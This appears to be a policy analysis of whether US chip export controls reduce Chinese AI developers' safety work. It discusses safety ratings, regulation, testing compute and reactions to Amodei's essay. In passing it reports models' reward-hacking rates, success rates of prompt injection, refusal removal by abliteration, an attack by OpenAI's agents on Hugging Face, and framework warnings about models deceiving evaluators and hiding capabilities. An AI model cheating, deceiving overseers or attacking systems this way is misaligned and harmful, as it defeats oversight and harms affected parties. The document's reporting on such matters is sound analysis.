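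Some of the gap between the countries also comes from the difference between open and closed models. In late 2026 Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, launched a public tracker that compares how models behave as agents. In its test of reward hacking, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Anthropic's best models 4.1%. Open-weight models from Zhipu and Moonshot were among the worst, along with one from the American company Nvidia. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that two closed American models also cheated often, xAI's 50.9% of the time and Google DeepMind's 62.8%. When attackers hid instructions in material that the models processed, they succeeded most often against an Nvidia model, compromising it 94.3% of the time.

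Concordia AI rates 47 frontier models on both capability and safety. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* uses these ratings to argue that most of the gap between the average American and Chinese safety ratings disappears without OpenAI and Anthropic. This matters for the argument that pressure leads developers to cut safety work, because Meta and xAI also do much less safety work than those two companies, even though they are not short of chips as Chinese start-ups are.

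### Ratings of the companies

The Future of Life Institute's index allows a similar comparison. Seven experts, one of them from Beijing, graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public material and a survey of the companies up to 3 June 2026. Zhipu answered the survey, but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not. These are the overall grades and those for the four areas closest to safety work on frontier models:

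| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | D | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- | F | D+ |
| Zhipu | D- | F | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D- | F | D |
| xAI | F | D- | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | F | D- |
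| Mistral | F | F | F | F | D- |

The three Chinese companies in the index do about as badly overall as Meta, xAI and the French company Mistral. On a scale where an A is worth 4, the Chinese companies average 0.74 and the other three average 0.77, while the three leaders average 2.32. The Chinese companies do worse than Meta and xAI on risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous capabilities and checks by outsiders. All three failed it, while Meta got a D+ and xAI got a D-.

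The grades partly measure openness, since a company that tests in private and doesn't answer the survey gets no credit for that testing. They also cover topics such as military use and whistleblower protection. The reviewers credited Zhipu with being more open than its Chinese peers and building some safety research into its products. They thought the ratings of all three Chinese companies largely reflected Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own initiative, and described leaving the most serious risks to the government as "complete passivity". DeepSeek's grade fell from a D in the previous edition to an F, and Zhipu's from a D to a D-, though OpenAI's and xAI's grades also fell.

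### Safeguards that survive open release

Few safeguards last once a company publishes a model's weights. Users can disable even the refusals trained into the model, for example by abliteration, which alters the weights directly. CAISI therefore treats its results for GLM-5.2 as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. FAR.AI adds that a developer can't fix copies already downloaded, so a jailbreak for an open-weight model keeps working indefinitely.

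Leaving knowledge out of a model, as Moonshot did with hacking, should last longer, because a user who wants the missing skill has to train it back in, which takes data, compute and expertise. An open-weight developer therefore has to filter what the model learns, measure what it can do and decide whether to publish the weights. Chinese companies have published little about measuring what their models can do, and without those measurements they can't make a good decision about publishing the weights.

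Open release also has safety benefits. The Tribune reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents because the more tightly restricted American models were less useful for the job.

### Binding rules

Chinese AI policy ranges from binding regulation to voluntary standards (Ng, *AI Policy in China*). The binding rules cover few of the frontier risks that concern people outside China.

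Chinese developers' main safety duty comes from the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) issued in 2023. A company must register any model that could influence public opinion and pass a security assessment before offering it to the public. According to Zhang and colleagues, the company must show, among other things, that the model upholds core socialist values, avoids discrimination, respects individual rights and is adequately reliable. The CAC sits under the Communist Party's Propaganda Department. The Party's own definitions of safety make up a substantial part of the CAC's tests, according to Lingua Sinica's *China Chatbot 26*, so much of the assessment is a check on political content.

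The registry also misses most changes to the models. In *China's AI Landscape*, Qian studied more than 6,000 entries and found that companies generally register a family of models once. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share an entry, although R1 attracted so much attention abroad because of its reasoning ability. The registry doesn't include models that a company uses only internally, so it would not have covered a case like Claude Mythos Preview in its first weeks.

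Rules from 2025 also require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities. Colville points out that they don't have to tell the public. The OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face became public because the victim disclosed it, and he thinks such a disclosure would be less likely in China.

The revised Cybersecurity Law of October 2025 mentions AI for the first time, but its new article lists things the government will do, such as supporting research and improving risk monitoring. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* notes that the article belongs to a chapter on state support and promotion. The article doesn't create duties for developers.

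Rules on agents may come closer to binding companies on frontier risk. In May 2026 the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry named "operational loss of control" as a danger of AI agents and told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. The instruction is broad and includes no test that a company could fail. China has also begun to draft a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, told reporters would be the first of its kind in the world. If the final standard includes specific tests, every developer would have to do a minimum of safety work, even under commercial pressure.

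The Chinese government can also intervene without issuing a rule. It has sent officials to AI companies there to discuss possible limits on releasing the most advanced models, according to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper *Delo*. The article also reports that China has no central body for AI safety and that several ministries and agencies share oversight of AI, some of them without enough technical expertise.

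### Guidance and standards

Official Chinese guidance goes much further on frontier risk than the binding rules do. The main guidance document is the AI Safety Governance Framework from TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards. The 2025 edition already covered weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control. The third edition, published on 14 September 2026, warns that models may take over outside resources without permission, deceive the people evaluating them and hide what they can do. SemiAnalysis notes that this edition imposes no mandatory duties based on a model's capabilities. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the yearly updates as a way for the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) to keep its influence without rushing to write new binding rules.

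The national standards have so far focused on more familiar problems. A recommended standard from April 2025 specifies how to test generative AI services for 31 kinds of risk, including illegal content, discrimination and unreliable service. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* describes the first group of standards as addressing current harms, not emerging frontier risks. This may change, as TC260 now has a working group on AI safety, chaired by Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which studies catastrophic risks. At the group's first meeting, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance", according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. TC260's 2026 priorities include agent safety.

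The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published the most detailed Chinese plan for handling frontier risk, the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, in July 2025. It resembles an American company's frontier safety policy:

1. Developers predict a model's capabilities before training it, test the model before release and keep monitoring it afterwards.
2. If the model approaches a yellow line, which serves as an early warning, the developer adds protections and closer supervision before going further.
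3. If the model crosses a red line, the developer may have to stop developing it or keep it from the public. For biology, one red line is making it easier to acquire and spread harmful agents.

The laboratory has also tested models against these lines, and in the first round no model crossed a red line or the yellow line for hacking. Later results from Concordia AI are less reassuring. In August 2026, a month after launching version 2.0 of its own monitoring platform, it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Earlier in the year it had found that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control was not.

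The framework is an example for companies to follow and has no legal force. Zhang and colleagues want regulators to require frontier developers to test for catastrophic risks and maintain similar safety policies. They argue that such policies would fit into the emergency planning system China already uses for disasters and epidemics.

### Company pledges

At the Seoul AI summit in 2024, Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign international promises on frontier safety. In December of that year, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a domestic version with very similar wording (Singer, 2025, *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*). They promised to assess their models before release, look for severe threats and be open about what their models can and can't do.

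An updated version in July 2025 asked companies to pay more attention to misuse in "frontier fields". Five companies that had not signed the first version joined, but DeepSeek was absent. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, though compliance elsewhere was also patchy. On this evidence, signing is a poor predictor of what a company will do, in China or abroad.

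*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) is a November report for the World Internet Conference, an international forum held in China. Its contributors include staff of Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and MiniMax. It recommends that developers test for dangerous capabilities before deployment wherever the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse, and that they set thresholds in advance. The report represents only its writers' views and does not bind the three companies, but it suggests that people inside them know what the missing safety work would involve.

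### Who checks the companies

The government-affiliated China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) regularly tests AI models for safety with the industry's cooperation. In July 2025 it tested 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu on writing code and rated two high risk. It was concerned partly with how often people without expertise could get complete attack code from a model. But CAICT made most of its results anonymous, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, so customers and foreign researchers can't tell which company needs to improve. Its newer benchmark adds tests for deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse. In a November 2025 report, CAICT treated loss of control as a medium-to-low priority, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*.

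The China AI Safety and Development Association, founded in February 2025, is China's counterpart to CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute, but as of June 2025 it did not appear to have the structure to test frontier models itself. *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a network of existing institutions that represents China abroad and advises the government. Its leading figures include Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister.

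According to Delo, the experts best able to judge a frontier model often work at research institutes that cannot inspect a company's internal records, order changes or require it to hand over a model. They can test open-weight models after release, as foreign researchers do, but they depend on the company's goodwill to see a model earlier, when finding a danger could still stop its release.

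## Whether chip shortages have reduced Chinese safety work

If chip shortages explain why Chinese developers publish so few tests for dangerous capabilities, their safety work should shrink when the United States tightens its chip controls and grow when it loosens them. It should also be weakest at the companies with the fewest chips. If pressure to catch up reduces safety work, companies should test less before release when they fall behind. The available evidence doesn't fit these predictions well, but it is too incomplete to rule out an effect. Limits on renting chips abroad, in force since November 2026, should provide a better test.

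### Safety activity when the controls changed

| Change in American policy | Chips reaching Chinese developers | Chinese safety activity |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023: ban extended to the A800 and H800 | Prices jumped | Nearly 15 papers a month on frontier safety over the next half-year |
| December 2024: limits on high-bandwidth memory | Renting abroad grew | 17 companies signed safety commitments that month, and a national safety association followed in February |
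| April to July 2025: H20 banned, then released | Beijing discouraged purchases | A detailed framework for frontier risk came out in July |
| January 2026: case-by-case review of H200 sales | Very few arrived before August | Safeguards against misuse improved, but safety against loss of control stagnated |
| November 2026: limits on renting abroad | Companies lost leases | Too early to tell |

In *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Concordia AI counted the papers in the first row and judged that the research had become much better and more relevant. Some of it covered misuse in biology and chemistry, or whether models seek power.

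Safety activity grew after the controls were tightened in earlier rounds, but this is weak evidence that they did no harm. Papers from the winter of 2023 probably relied on chips that researchers already had. The count covers Chinese research in general, not only companies, and pledges and frameworks need hardly any compute. More capable models also gave everyone more reason to think about safety. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, found that China began to talk more concretely about catastrophic risks after DeepSeek released R1. With more chips, safety work might have grown faster.

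Stricter rules also didn't always mean fewer chips. The October 2023 rule did cause a shock. The price of an A100 rose from about 40,000 yuan to nearly 250,000 during 2023, according to *中国AI大迁徙* (2026), an account of the hunt for chips published on the Chinese business site Huxiu. But the rules covered sales and not rentals, so developers began to train models in data centres abroad and bring the finished weights home. In early 2025, four engineers flew to Malaysia with 80 terabytes of training data in their suitcases because sending it over the internet could have taken months. IFP estimates that by the end of 2026 Chinese companies could use the equivalent of about a million H100s abroad, three-quarters of them in South-East Asia. According to 80,000 Hours, Chinese companies also bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and design graphics cards for AI work in 2026. Chinese developers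 probably had more compute every year while the law got stricter, so the dates of the rules are a poor guide to when the shortage was worst.

Nobody has yet been able to test whether safety work recovers when controls loosen, because no loosening has brought in many more chips. Beijing warned companies against the H20 within weeks of its release, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025). In 2026 most of the H200s stayed outside mainland China. In May, BIS (2026) told exporters that they need a licence to send advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever the chips go.

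Some evidence suggests that chip scarcity changed what researchers worked on. Jin and colleagues found that Chinese research shifted towards compressing models and running them more efficiently after the 2022 export controls. They didn't measure safety research, so it is unclear whether the new work displaced it.

A chip shortage could explain the uneven progress that Concordia AI found in early 2026, because teaching a model to refuse requests takes fairly little computing power, while research on keeping models under control needs many experiments. But Chinese regulators have also paid much more attention to harmful content than to loss of control, which could explain the same pattern.

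### Companies with many chips and companies with few

The gap between rich and poor Chinese developers is very large. In November, Oracle withdrew from a five-year lease with Tencent, worth about $7 billion, for about 100,000 chips in South-East Asia. Moonshot's lease in Indonesia, reportedly meant for its next flagship model, was worth $150 million. If chips determined safety work, the large companies should be clearly ahead in it.

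As far as outsiders can tell, chip shortages have not led Chinese start-ups to do less safety work than richer Chinese companies. The Future of Life Institute's safety index gave Alibaba and the start-up Zhipu the same overall grade, a D-. Zhipu also released GLM-5.3 in stages, and Moonshot, another start-up, removed hacking material from its training data. In Holistic AI's jailbreak tests, the model from MiniMax, also a start-up, did far better than one of Alibaba's. The institute's index did not include ByteDance or Tencent, so Alibaba is the only rich Chinese company with a grade to compare.

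DeepSeek best fits the claim that chip shortages have reduced Chinese safety work. It kept its main training in China when its competitors moved theirs abroad, waited for Huawei's chips to improve, and received an F for safety. But the grade partly reflects its failure to answer the institute's survey, and DeepSeek has published some of the most detailed accounts of its own agents misbehaving.

A company's wealth is also a poor measure of how many chips its AI researchers can use. Alibaba sells compute to cloud customers, so its model team may have little left for experiments even when the company as a whole has plenty.

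### What Chinese developers say about dividing their compute

Lin Junyang, then the technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, described the compute shortage at a Beijing conference in January 2026. His remarks are translated in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). Lin thought American companies had 10 to 100 times as much compute and put a huge amount of it into next-generation research. He said Alibaba used the vast majority of its compute to deliver what it had promised. In this account, the shortage reduces research into next-generation models, and Lin does not mention safety.

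Other statements are also about customers and new models. Three days after releasing Kimi K3 in July, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers because demand was close to the limit of what its chips could handle. When DeepSeek released V4 in April, it said that a shortage of high-end compute limited its service and that prices would fall once new Huawei systems arrived. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said of the rental limits, "It sets everyone back in China." A company has little reason to mention its safety budget in a notice to subscribers, so the lack of any mention of safety cuts doesn't show that there were none.

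At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, several Chinese contacts told Alvin Wang Graylin that American restrictions leave developers with fewer resources for testing, and that companies short of resources are more likely to cut corners (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026, *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*). They said the United States would make more compute available if it really cared about safety.

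This is the most direct testimony for the claim, but Graylin reports no test that a company dropped for lack of chips. The speakers also had an interest in saying this, since Chinese companies want more chips and fewer restrictions. Graylin found that Chinese developers generally treat safety as obeying the rules, already consider those rules a burden, and mostly do not prioritize loss of control. A company with that attitude would probably use extra chips for customers or for the research that Lin said was short of them. This is a serious problem for the third premise of the pressure argument, that Chinese developers would do more safety work without the pressure.

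### How much compute safety work needs

Chinese developers have not published what their safety tests cost in chips, but a rough estimate is possible. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, and Huxiu puts the cost of the final run at about $5.6 million. At $2 an hour per chip, that is about 2.8 million chip-hours. A thorough hacking test could be modelled on CAISI's test of GLM-5.2, which had ten tasks of up to 300 turns each:

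1. Running all ten tasks 100 times takes at most 300,000 turns.
2. If the model writes 2,000 tokens (fragments of words) per turn, it writes 600 million tokens in all.
3. If a server with eight chips produces 2,000 tokens a second, the work takes about 83 hours, or 670 chip-hours.
4. Allowing ten times as much for reading long files and repeating failed runs gives 6,700 chip-hours, or about 0.24% of the training run.

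Twenty sets of tests this size, covering biology, deception, self-replication and other dangers, would use about 5%. The speed and the number of tokens are assumptions, so the true share could be several times higher or lower. Newer models are also larger, so both training and testing them take more compute. DeepSeek's figure leaves out the experiments before the final run, and including them would make testing's share smaller.

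Safety testing doesn't need the scarcest chips. Training a frontier model takes thousands of similar chips on a fast network, but a test consists of many separate conversations that can run on small groups of older or Chinese chips. China had spare chips of this kind in 2023 and 2024, when projects for more than 500 local computing centres were announced. Many of the centres that opened stood empty because their scattered chips could not train large models. Such chips are probably harder to find now, because safety tests have to compete for them with paying customers. ByteDance's chatbot, Doubao, has more than 200 million daily users, and Huxiu reports that serving users is taking chips away from training.

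Training model variants for alignment research takes much more compute. If one round of post-training, the later stage that shapes how a model behaves, used 5% as much compute as the main run, comparing ten variants would use half as much as the main run. Monitoring AI agents also takes a lot of compute, which OpenAI estimates at 20% of the compute being monitored. Some of this work can run on Chinese hardware, though. DeepSeek completed post-training of V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on about 1,000 Huawei chips.

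A chip shortage is a plausible reason for doing little alignment research, but a poor one for not testing whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. Those are the missing tests that matter most to people outside China, and a company that wanted to run them could probably find the chips.

### Whether developers that are behind rush their models

Chinese developers may release models soon after finishing them, as ChinaTalk's analysis of the American lead suggests, but a chip shortage slows development. DeepSeek took 15 months to go from R1 to V4. A planned successor to R1 was repeatedly delayed because training on Huawei's chips suffered from instability, software faults and slow connections between chips. Moonshot released major models in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. Zhipu missed its November release date for GLM-5.5 and instead released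 GLM-5.4, built on an existing smaller model.

These delays are evidence against the simplest version of catch-up pressure, in which a developer that is behind releases models as fast as it can. But DeepSeek spent the extra time on failed training, so its late models were not necessarily better tested. A company months behind schedule also has more reason to release a model the day it is ready. The interval that matters for safety is the time between the end of training and release, which Chinese companies seldom disclose.

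Most of the safety results that SemiAnalysis counted came out after launch, which suggests that some companies test a model, or at least write up the tests, after releasing it. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 without enough chips to meet demand, which could also be a sign of haste, or Moonshot may simply have underestimated demand.

### Other reasons for thin safety work

Low revenue is part of the problem. According to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic. Chinese users pay little for chatbots, and most of the companies give their best models away. Export controls lower revenue further, since Moonshot had to turn subscribers away for lack of chips, but they didn't create the gap.

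Inexperienced staff may be a bigger reason for the missing tests than chip shortages. Wu, Denain and Ho (2026), in *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, found that Chinese developers asked for an average of 1.6 years of experience, while American developers asked for 5.5. Among only the Chinese postings that stated a figure, the average was 3.4.

Many of the researchers who build Chinese models are still students. In Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs*, the American AI researcher Nathan Lambert describes visiting most of the leading companies in 2026. Far fewer of the researchers there had developed opinions on long-term risks than their American counterparts, and several seemed puzzled by the questions. They saw their job as building the best model. An anonymous reader who claimed to work at one of the companies commented that an engineering mindset, and power,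 often crowd out moral and political thinking. But in Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, a researcher who trains agents at one Chinese company said they took some of their safety cues from METR, an American organisation that tests AI agents.

Chinese developers also compete fiercely with each other. At the January conference, Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, described them as constantly chasing and overtaking one another, and Lambert found that they all feared ByteDance. This pressure to catch up would exist whatever the United States did.

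The Chinese government gives companies little reason to look for frontier risks. Regulators focus on content. Graylin reports that local leaders, who help AI companies with offices, compute and contacts, are held responsible for jobs, tax revenue, innovation and social stability. Foreign customers don't seem to demand much safety either. The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated in November that 89% of American companies' spending on open models went to Chinese ones, with Kimi alone taking a 61% share. Buyers who cared about safeguards would have had good reason to hesitate before choosing these models.

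A chip shortage may indirectly weaken a developer's safeguards by moving users to other companies' servers, although releasing the weights weakens them however many chips the developer has. To reduce demand on its own chips, Moonshot is working with American cloud companies that run Kimi K3 on theirs and share the revenue. Users who reach K3 that way don't go through Moonshot's own monitoring. With more chips, Moonshot could serve more of them itself. Chinese developers told Graylin that they release open models for commercial reasons, so more chips might change who runs the models without leading the companies to stop releasing the weights.

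Comparisons with American and European companies help test the claim that chip shortages reduce safety work. Chan reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. Yet Meta got a poor grade from the Future of Life Institute, as did xAI, which also has far more chips than any Chinese start-up. France's Mistral, which can buy Nvidia's best chips, did no better than DeepSeek in the institute's index. Major developers' average transparency score fell from 58 to 40, according to a Fudan University commentary on the 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field.

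Plenty of compute is clearly not enough to produce safety work, and a company can neglect that work without any American pressure. A shortage could still hold back companies that want to do more. The comparison also can't show what Zhipu or Moonshot would do with Meta's budget, since companies differ in much more than chips.

### The limits on renting chips

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 provides a better test because it cuts off the chips that Chinese developers had been using to get round earlier controls. It covers data centres outside the United States that give Chinese companies more compute than roughly 750 H100s. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that data centres already doing so have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, which BIS will decide case by case. If a data centre can't or won't identify its customers,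 that raises a red flag, and suppliers may have to assume that it serves Chinese companies.

The effects on development were visible within days. Moonshot reportedly scrapped its Indonesian lease. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that Moonshot expects to go 12 months or more between major releases, instead of six, if it loses all its compute abroad. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, might not appear until mid-2027. The company is looking for chips in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using theirs.

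The shortages also affect the large groups. According to The Straits Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*, Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan (over $4 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027 and may move half of its Nvidia budget to Chinese suppliers. But Chinese factories can't make enough chips to meet demand, and sources expect Tencent's total spending to fall.

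Zhipu's delay is a weaker test than it seems. The company had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, so the model must already have been late, or nearly late, when the rule took effect. One of the sources blamed the delay partly on American companies' improving defences against distillation. The new rule could push the release into 2027. Chan told VOA that the defences slow post-training, while the rule's rental limits mainly affect the huge training runs that give a new flagship its basic abilities.

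This difference matters for safety work because companies that train abroad usually serve their users from chips in China, so they can test a finished model there without renting anything. The rule could still affect testing indirectly, because training that moves back to China will compete for chips with testing and serving customers. Even so, considerable compute stays below the threshold. On the estimate above, 750 H100s could run all twenty sets of tests in about a week.

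The rule affects some companies more than others, so their responses can be compared. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on data centres abroad, while other developers combine Nvidia's chips with Chinese ones. DeepSeek trains mainly in China. If shortages reduce safety work, Moonshot and Alibaba should cut back more than DeepSeek after February. Moonshot is especially worth watching because it had just accepted a restriction that weakened Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking score. If it drops that restriction for K4, or publishes less about its tests, that will be the first good example of shortages reducing safety work. If it keeps the restriction and uses the longer wait to test more, the rule will have had the opposite effect.

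Other things are changing at the same time, however. Distillation is getting harder, and Moonshot has reportedly switched to copying models from Google and Meta. China's planned safety standard for agents could increase testing at every company. Beijing may also let in the H200s waiting in Hong Kong, which would ease the shortage just as the test begins.

### What the evidence supports and what would settle it

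On present evidence, chip shortages are not the main reason that Chinese companies publish so few tests for dangerous capabilities. Those tests take little compute compared with training, richer companies don't clearly do more of them, and companies outside China with plenty of chips often lack them too. Shortages more plausibly limit alignment research, which needs much more compute, and give companies a reason to let others run their models. Chinese companies are probably under pressure to catch up, but much of it comes from other Chinese companies. These conclusions rely heavily on what companies choose to publish, so a cut in private testing could have gone unnoticed.

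The most useful evidence would be monthly data on how much each company used its chips for training, for customers and for safety, starting before the October 2023 rule. Companies are unlikely to publish this, but outside researchers could fill some of the gap. They could repeat Wu and colleagues' collection of job postings after February 2027 and count safety jobs, which the study's published categories left out. They could also apply Jin and colleagues' method to safety papers by company staff, comparing the months before and after each rule.

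Some of the data already exists in the mostly anonymous CAICT results that ChinAI described. If CAICT named the models and repeated the tests in 2027, outsiders could compare a rich company, Alibaba, with two start-ups, DeepSeek and Zhipu, before and after the rental limits. The tests would cover Moonshot, the start-up most exposed to the rule, only if it joined them.

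## How American hostility changes the Chinese view of AI safety

Chip shortages and the race to catch up affect a developer's resources and schedule, while distrust could lead even a company with plenty of chips to ignore American warnings. The best case is the Chinese reaction to Amodei's September 2026 essay, because the same essay called for both slower AI development and tighter limits on China. Chinese officials, state newspapers and researchers attacked his motives within days. Far fewer denied that AI is dangerous, and nobody has yet shown that the quarrel reduced any Chinese company's safety work.

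### The official replies

In his essay of 12 September, Amodei accepted that slowing AI worldwide would require China's cooperation, but he also wrote that his measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) lists some of these measures, including an end to sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and a crackdown on smuggling and on remote access to data centres.

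Global Times, a tabloid under the Communist Party's *People's Daily*, replied the next day. Its editorial accused Amodei of wanting to strangle Chinese development first and negotiate a slowdown with Beijing afterwards, according to ABC Color's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU* (2026). The editorial objected to the chip ban, the campaign against distillation, and Amodei's call for American companies to guard their model weights against theft. Protecting weights is ordinary safety work that Chinese companies also need to do, but Global Times treated it as part of a plan against China, a small example of how distrust can discredit a safety measure.

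The same editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and warned that excluding China would increase the "risks of loss of control in global AI development", as NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"* reports. Global Times was therefore using the danger of AI as an argument against American policy, which would make no sense if its editors thought the danger was invented.

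On Monday, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). He was probably rejecting warnings about China more than warnings about AI, though some headlines took his remark as a dismissal of AI risk. Mint's *As Trump dismisses AI fears, China calls them ‘fearmongering’* reports that he had been asked whether China's AI industry threatened the United States.

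*China Daily*, a state-run English-language newspaper, gave the fullest account of American motives, saying that Amodei and the executives who backed him wanted to blunt China's progress, win favourable policies at home and keep investors excited. It also compared their proposed coordination to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list. Even so, Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* (2026) quotes the newspaper as wanting the two countries to cooperate on risks neither can manage alone.

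In the harshest statement, the Commerce Ministry said the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". Stan presents this as an answer to Amodei, but Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* dates it to the Wednesday before Amodei's essay. The ministry was responding to American security agencies, which had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation. Official distrust was therefore high before Amodei tied the restrictions to a plan for safety.

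Global Times also interviewed three Chinese researchers. Xiao Qian, a vice dean at Tsinghua University's institute for AI governance, said Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic from Chinese open models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, said technology companies gain in the short term by exaggerating AI's dangers. He added that people should still take the long-term risks seriously and that safety rules shouldn't be entirely zero-sum. A state newspaper chose these researchers, so they are not a fair sample of Chinese experts.

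Some Americans share their suspicion. The American investor Chamath Palihapitiya said Amodei's plan would concentrate enormous power in Anthropic. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how American technology companies have used the Chinese threat to resist regulation since at least 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restrictions on facial recognition would let Chinese rivals get ahead.

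It is also hard to blame distrust for Beijing's refusal to slow down. Washington refused too, and Beijing might well have refused a friendlier proposal. Trump called the campaign for a slowdown a "SICK conspiracy". *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that before meeting Xi on 24 September, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed.

### Liu Shengyu's post

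DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu published a personal blog post the day after Amodei's essay. Liu writes kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip, and he expected AI to write them as well as he does within six months to a year. VietNamNet's *Lời thú nhận gây bão của kỹ sư phòng thí nghiệm AI* gives his two reasons for continuing to improve a technology that will replace him. He loves the work, which he compares to an athlete breaking a personal record, and he thinks stopping would achieve nothing, because other companies' models would advance and end his career even if he slacked off or sabotaged a training run.

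The second reason is competition. Liu did not say the other companies were American, and an engineer at OpenAI could give the same reason, with Anthropic as the competitor. Fudenberg and Koh's model contains the same reasoning. More trust between the United States and China would not remove this reason, since Chinese companies would still compete with each other.

Liu's distrust is clearer when he discusses who should control AI. He describes two possible futures. In one, AI makes everybody much better off. In the other, which he compares to the video game *Cyberpunk 2077*, a few companies control most resources and everyone else has to make do with weak AI. He doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to offer advanced AI openly and cheaply. He wrote that Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI would be as serious as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies, though he admitted he was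 being dramatic. He said he joined DeepSeek and stayed because of its open releases.

The post had more than 100,000 views in two days, according to the South Korean news site iNews24. Liu then wrote that he had not meant the post as an attack on Anthropic and that the views were his own. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* found overwhelming support for him on Zhihu and Xiaohongshu, two sites where Chinese technologists gather. Some commenters dismissed Amodei's warnings as alarmism and others called Anthropic "techno-fascist". Several prominent Chinese outlets, one of them state-owned, covered the post sympathetically. By 18 September DeepSeek had neither endorsed it nor asked Liu to take it down.

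ChinaTalk's explanation is that Chinese technologists once believed they shared ideals and business sense with their American counterparts, and are now discovering that some Americans see themselves as fighting a new Cold War. At a machine-learning conference in Seoul that summer, the ChinaTalk writer told a Chinese attendee that Amodei supports export controls because he believes democracies should lead in a technology this powerful. The attendee, who reads AI papers and works closely with researchers, found this almost too simple to be true. Someone who can't believe the stated reason is likely to look for a hidden one, and Anthropic's commercial interests are an obvious candidate.

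The comments are weaker evidence of what Chinese AI researchers think. People who agree with a viral post are more likely to comment on it. Censorship also discourages some opinions, so anyone who sympathised with Amodei had good reason to keep quiet. Liu broke off a remark about communism because he feared the censors would block it.

Chinese engineers were already suspicious of Amodei before 2026. According to Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible*, when he wrote about DeepSeek and export controls in early 2025, many of the engineers, product managers and investors in the author's chat groups thought he wasn't entirely wrong but had left out important facts. The author's summary was that Amodei's piece felt "a bit small-minded". The public comments of 2026 were far angrier, though people are often more measured in private groups.

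### From distrust to less safety work

Distrust could reduce safety work by weakening the people inside a company who argue for it. Suppose an engineer at a Chinese start-up asks for three weeks to test whether a new model could help someone make a pathogen. Much of the published evidence that such tests are necessary comes from Anthropic, OpenAI and the American and British governments. If the managers believe that Anthropic exaggerates dangers to slow its competitors, they will see the request as helping a competitor. An engineer who keeps making such requests will lose influence, and colleagues may learn not to make them.

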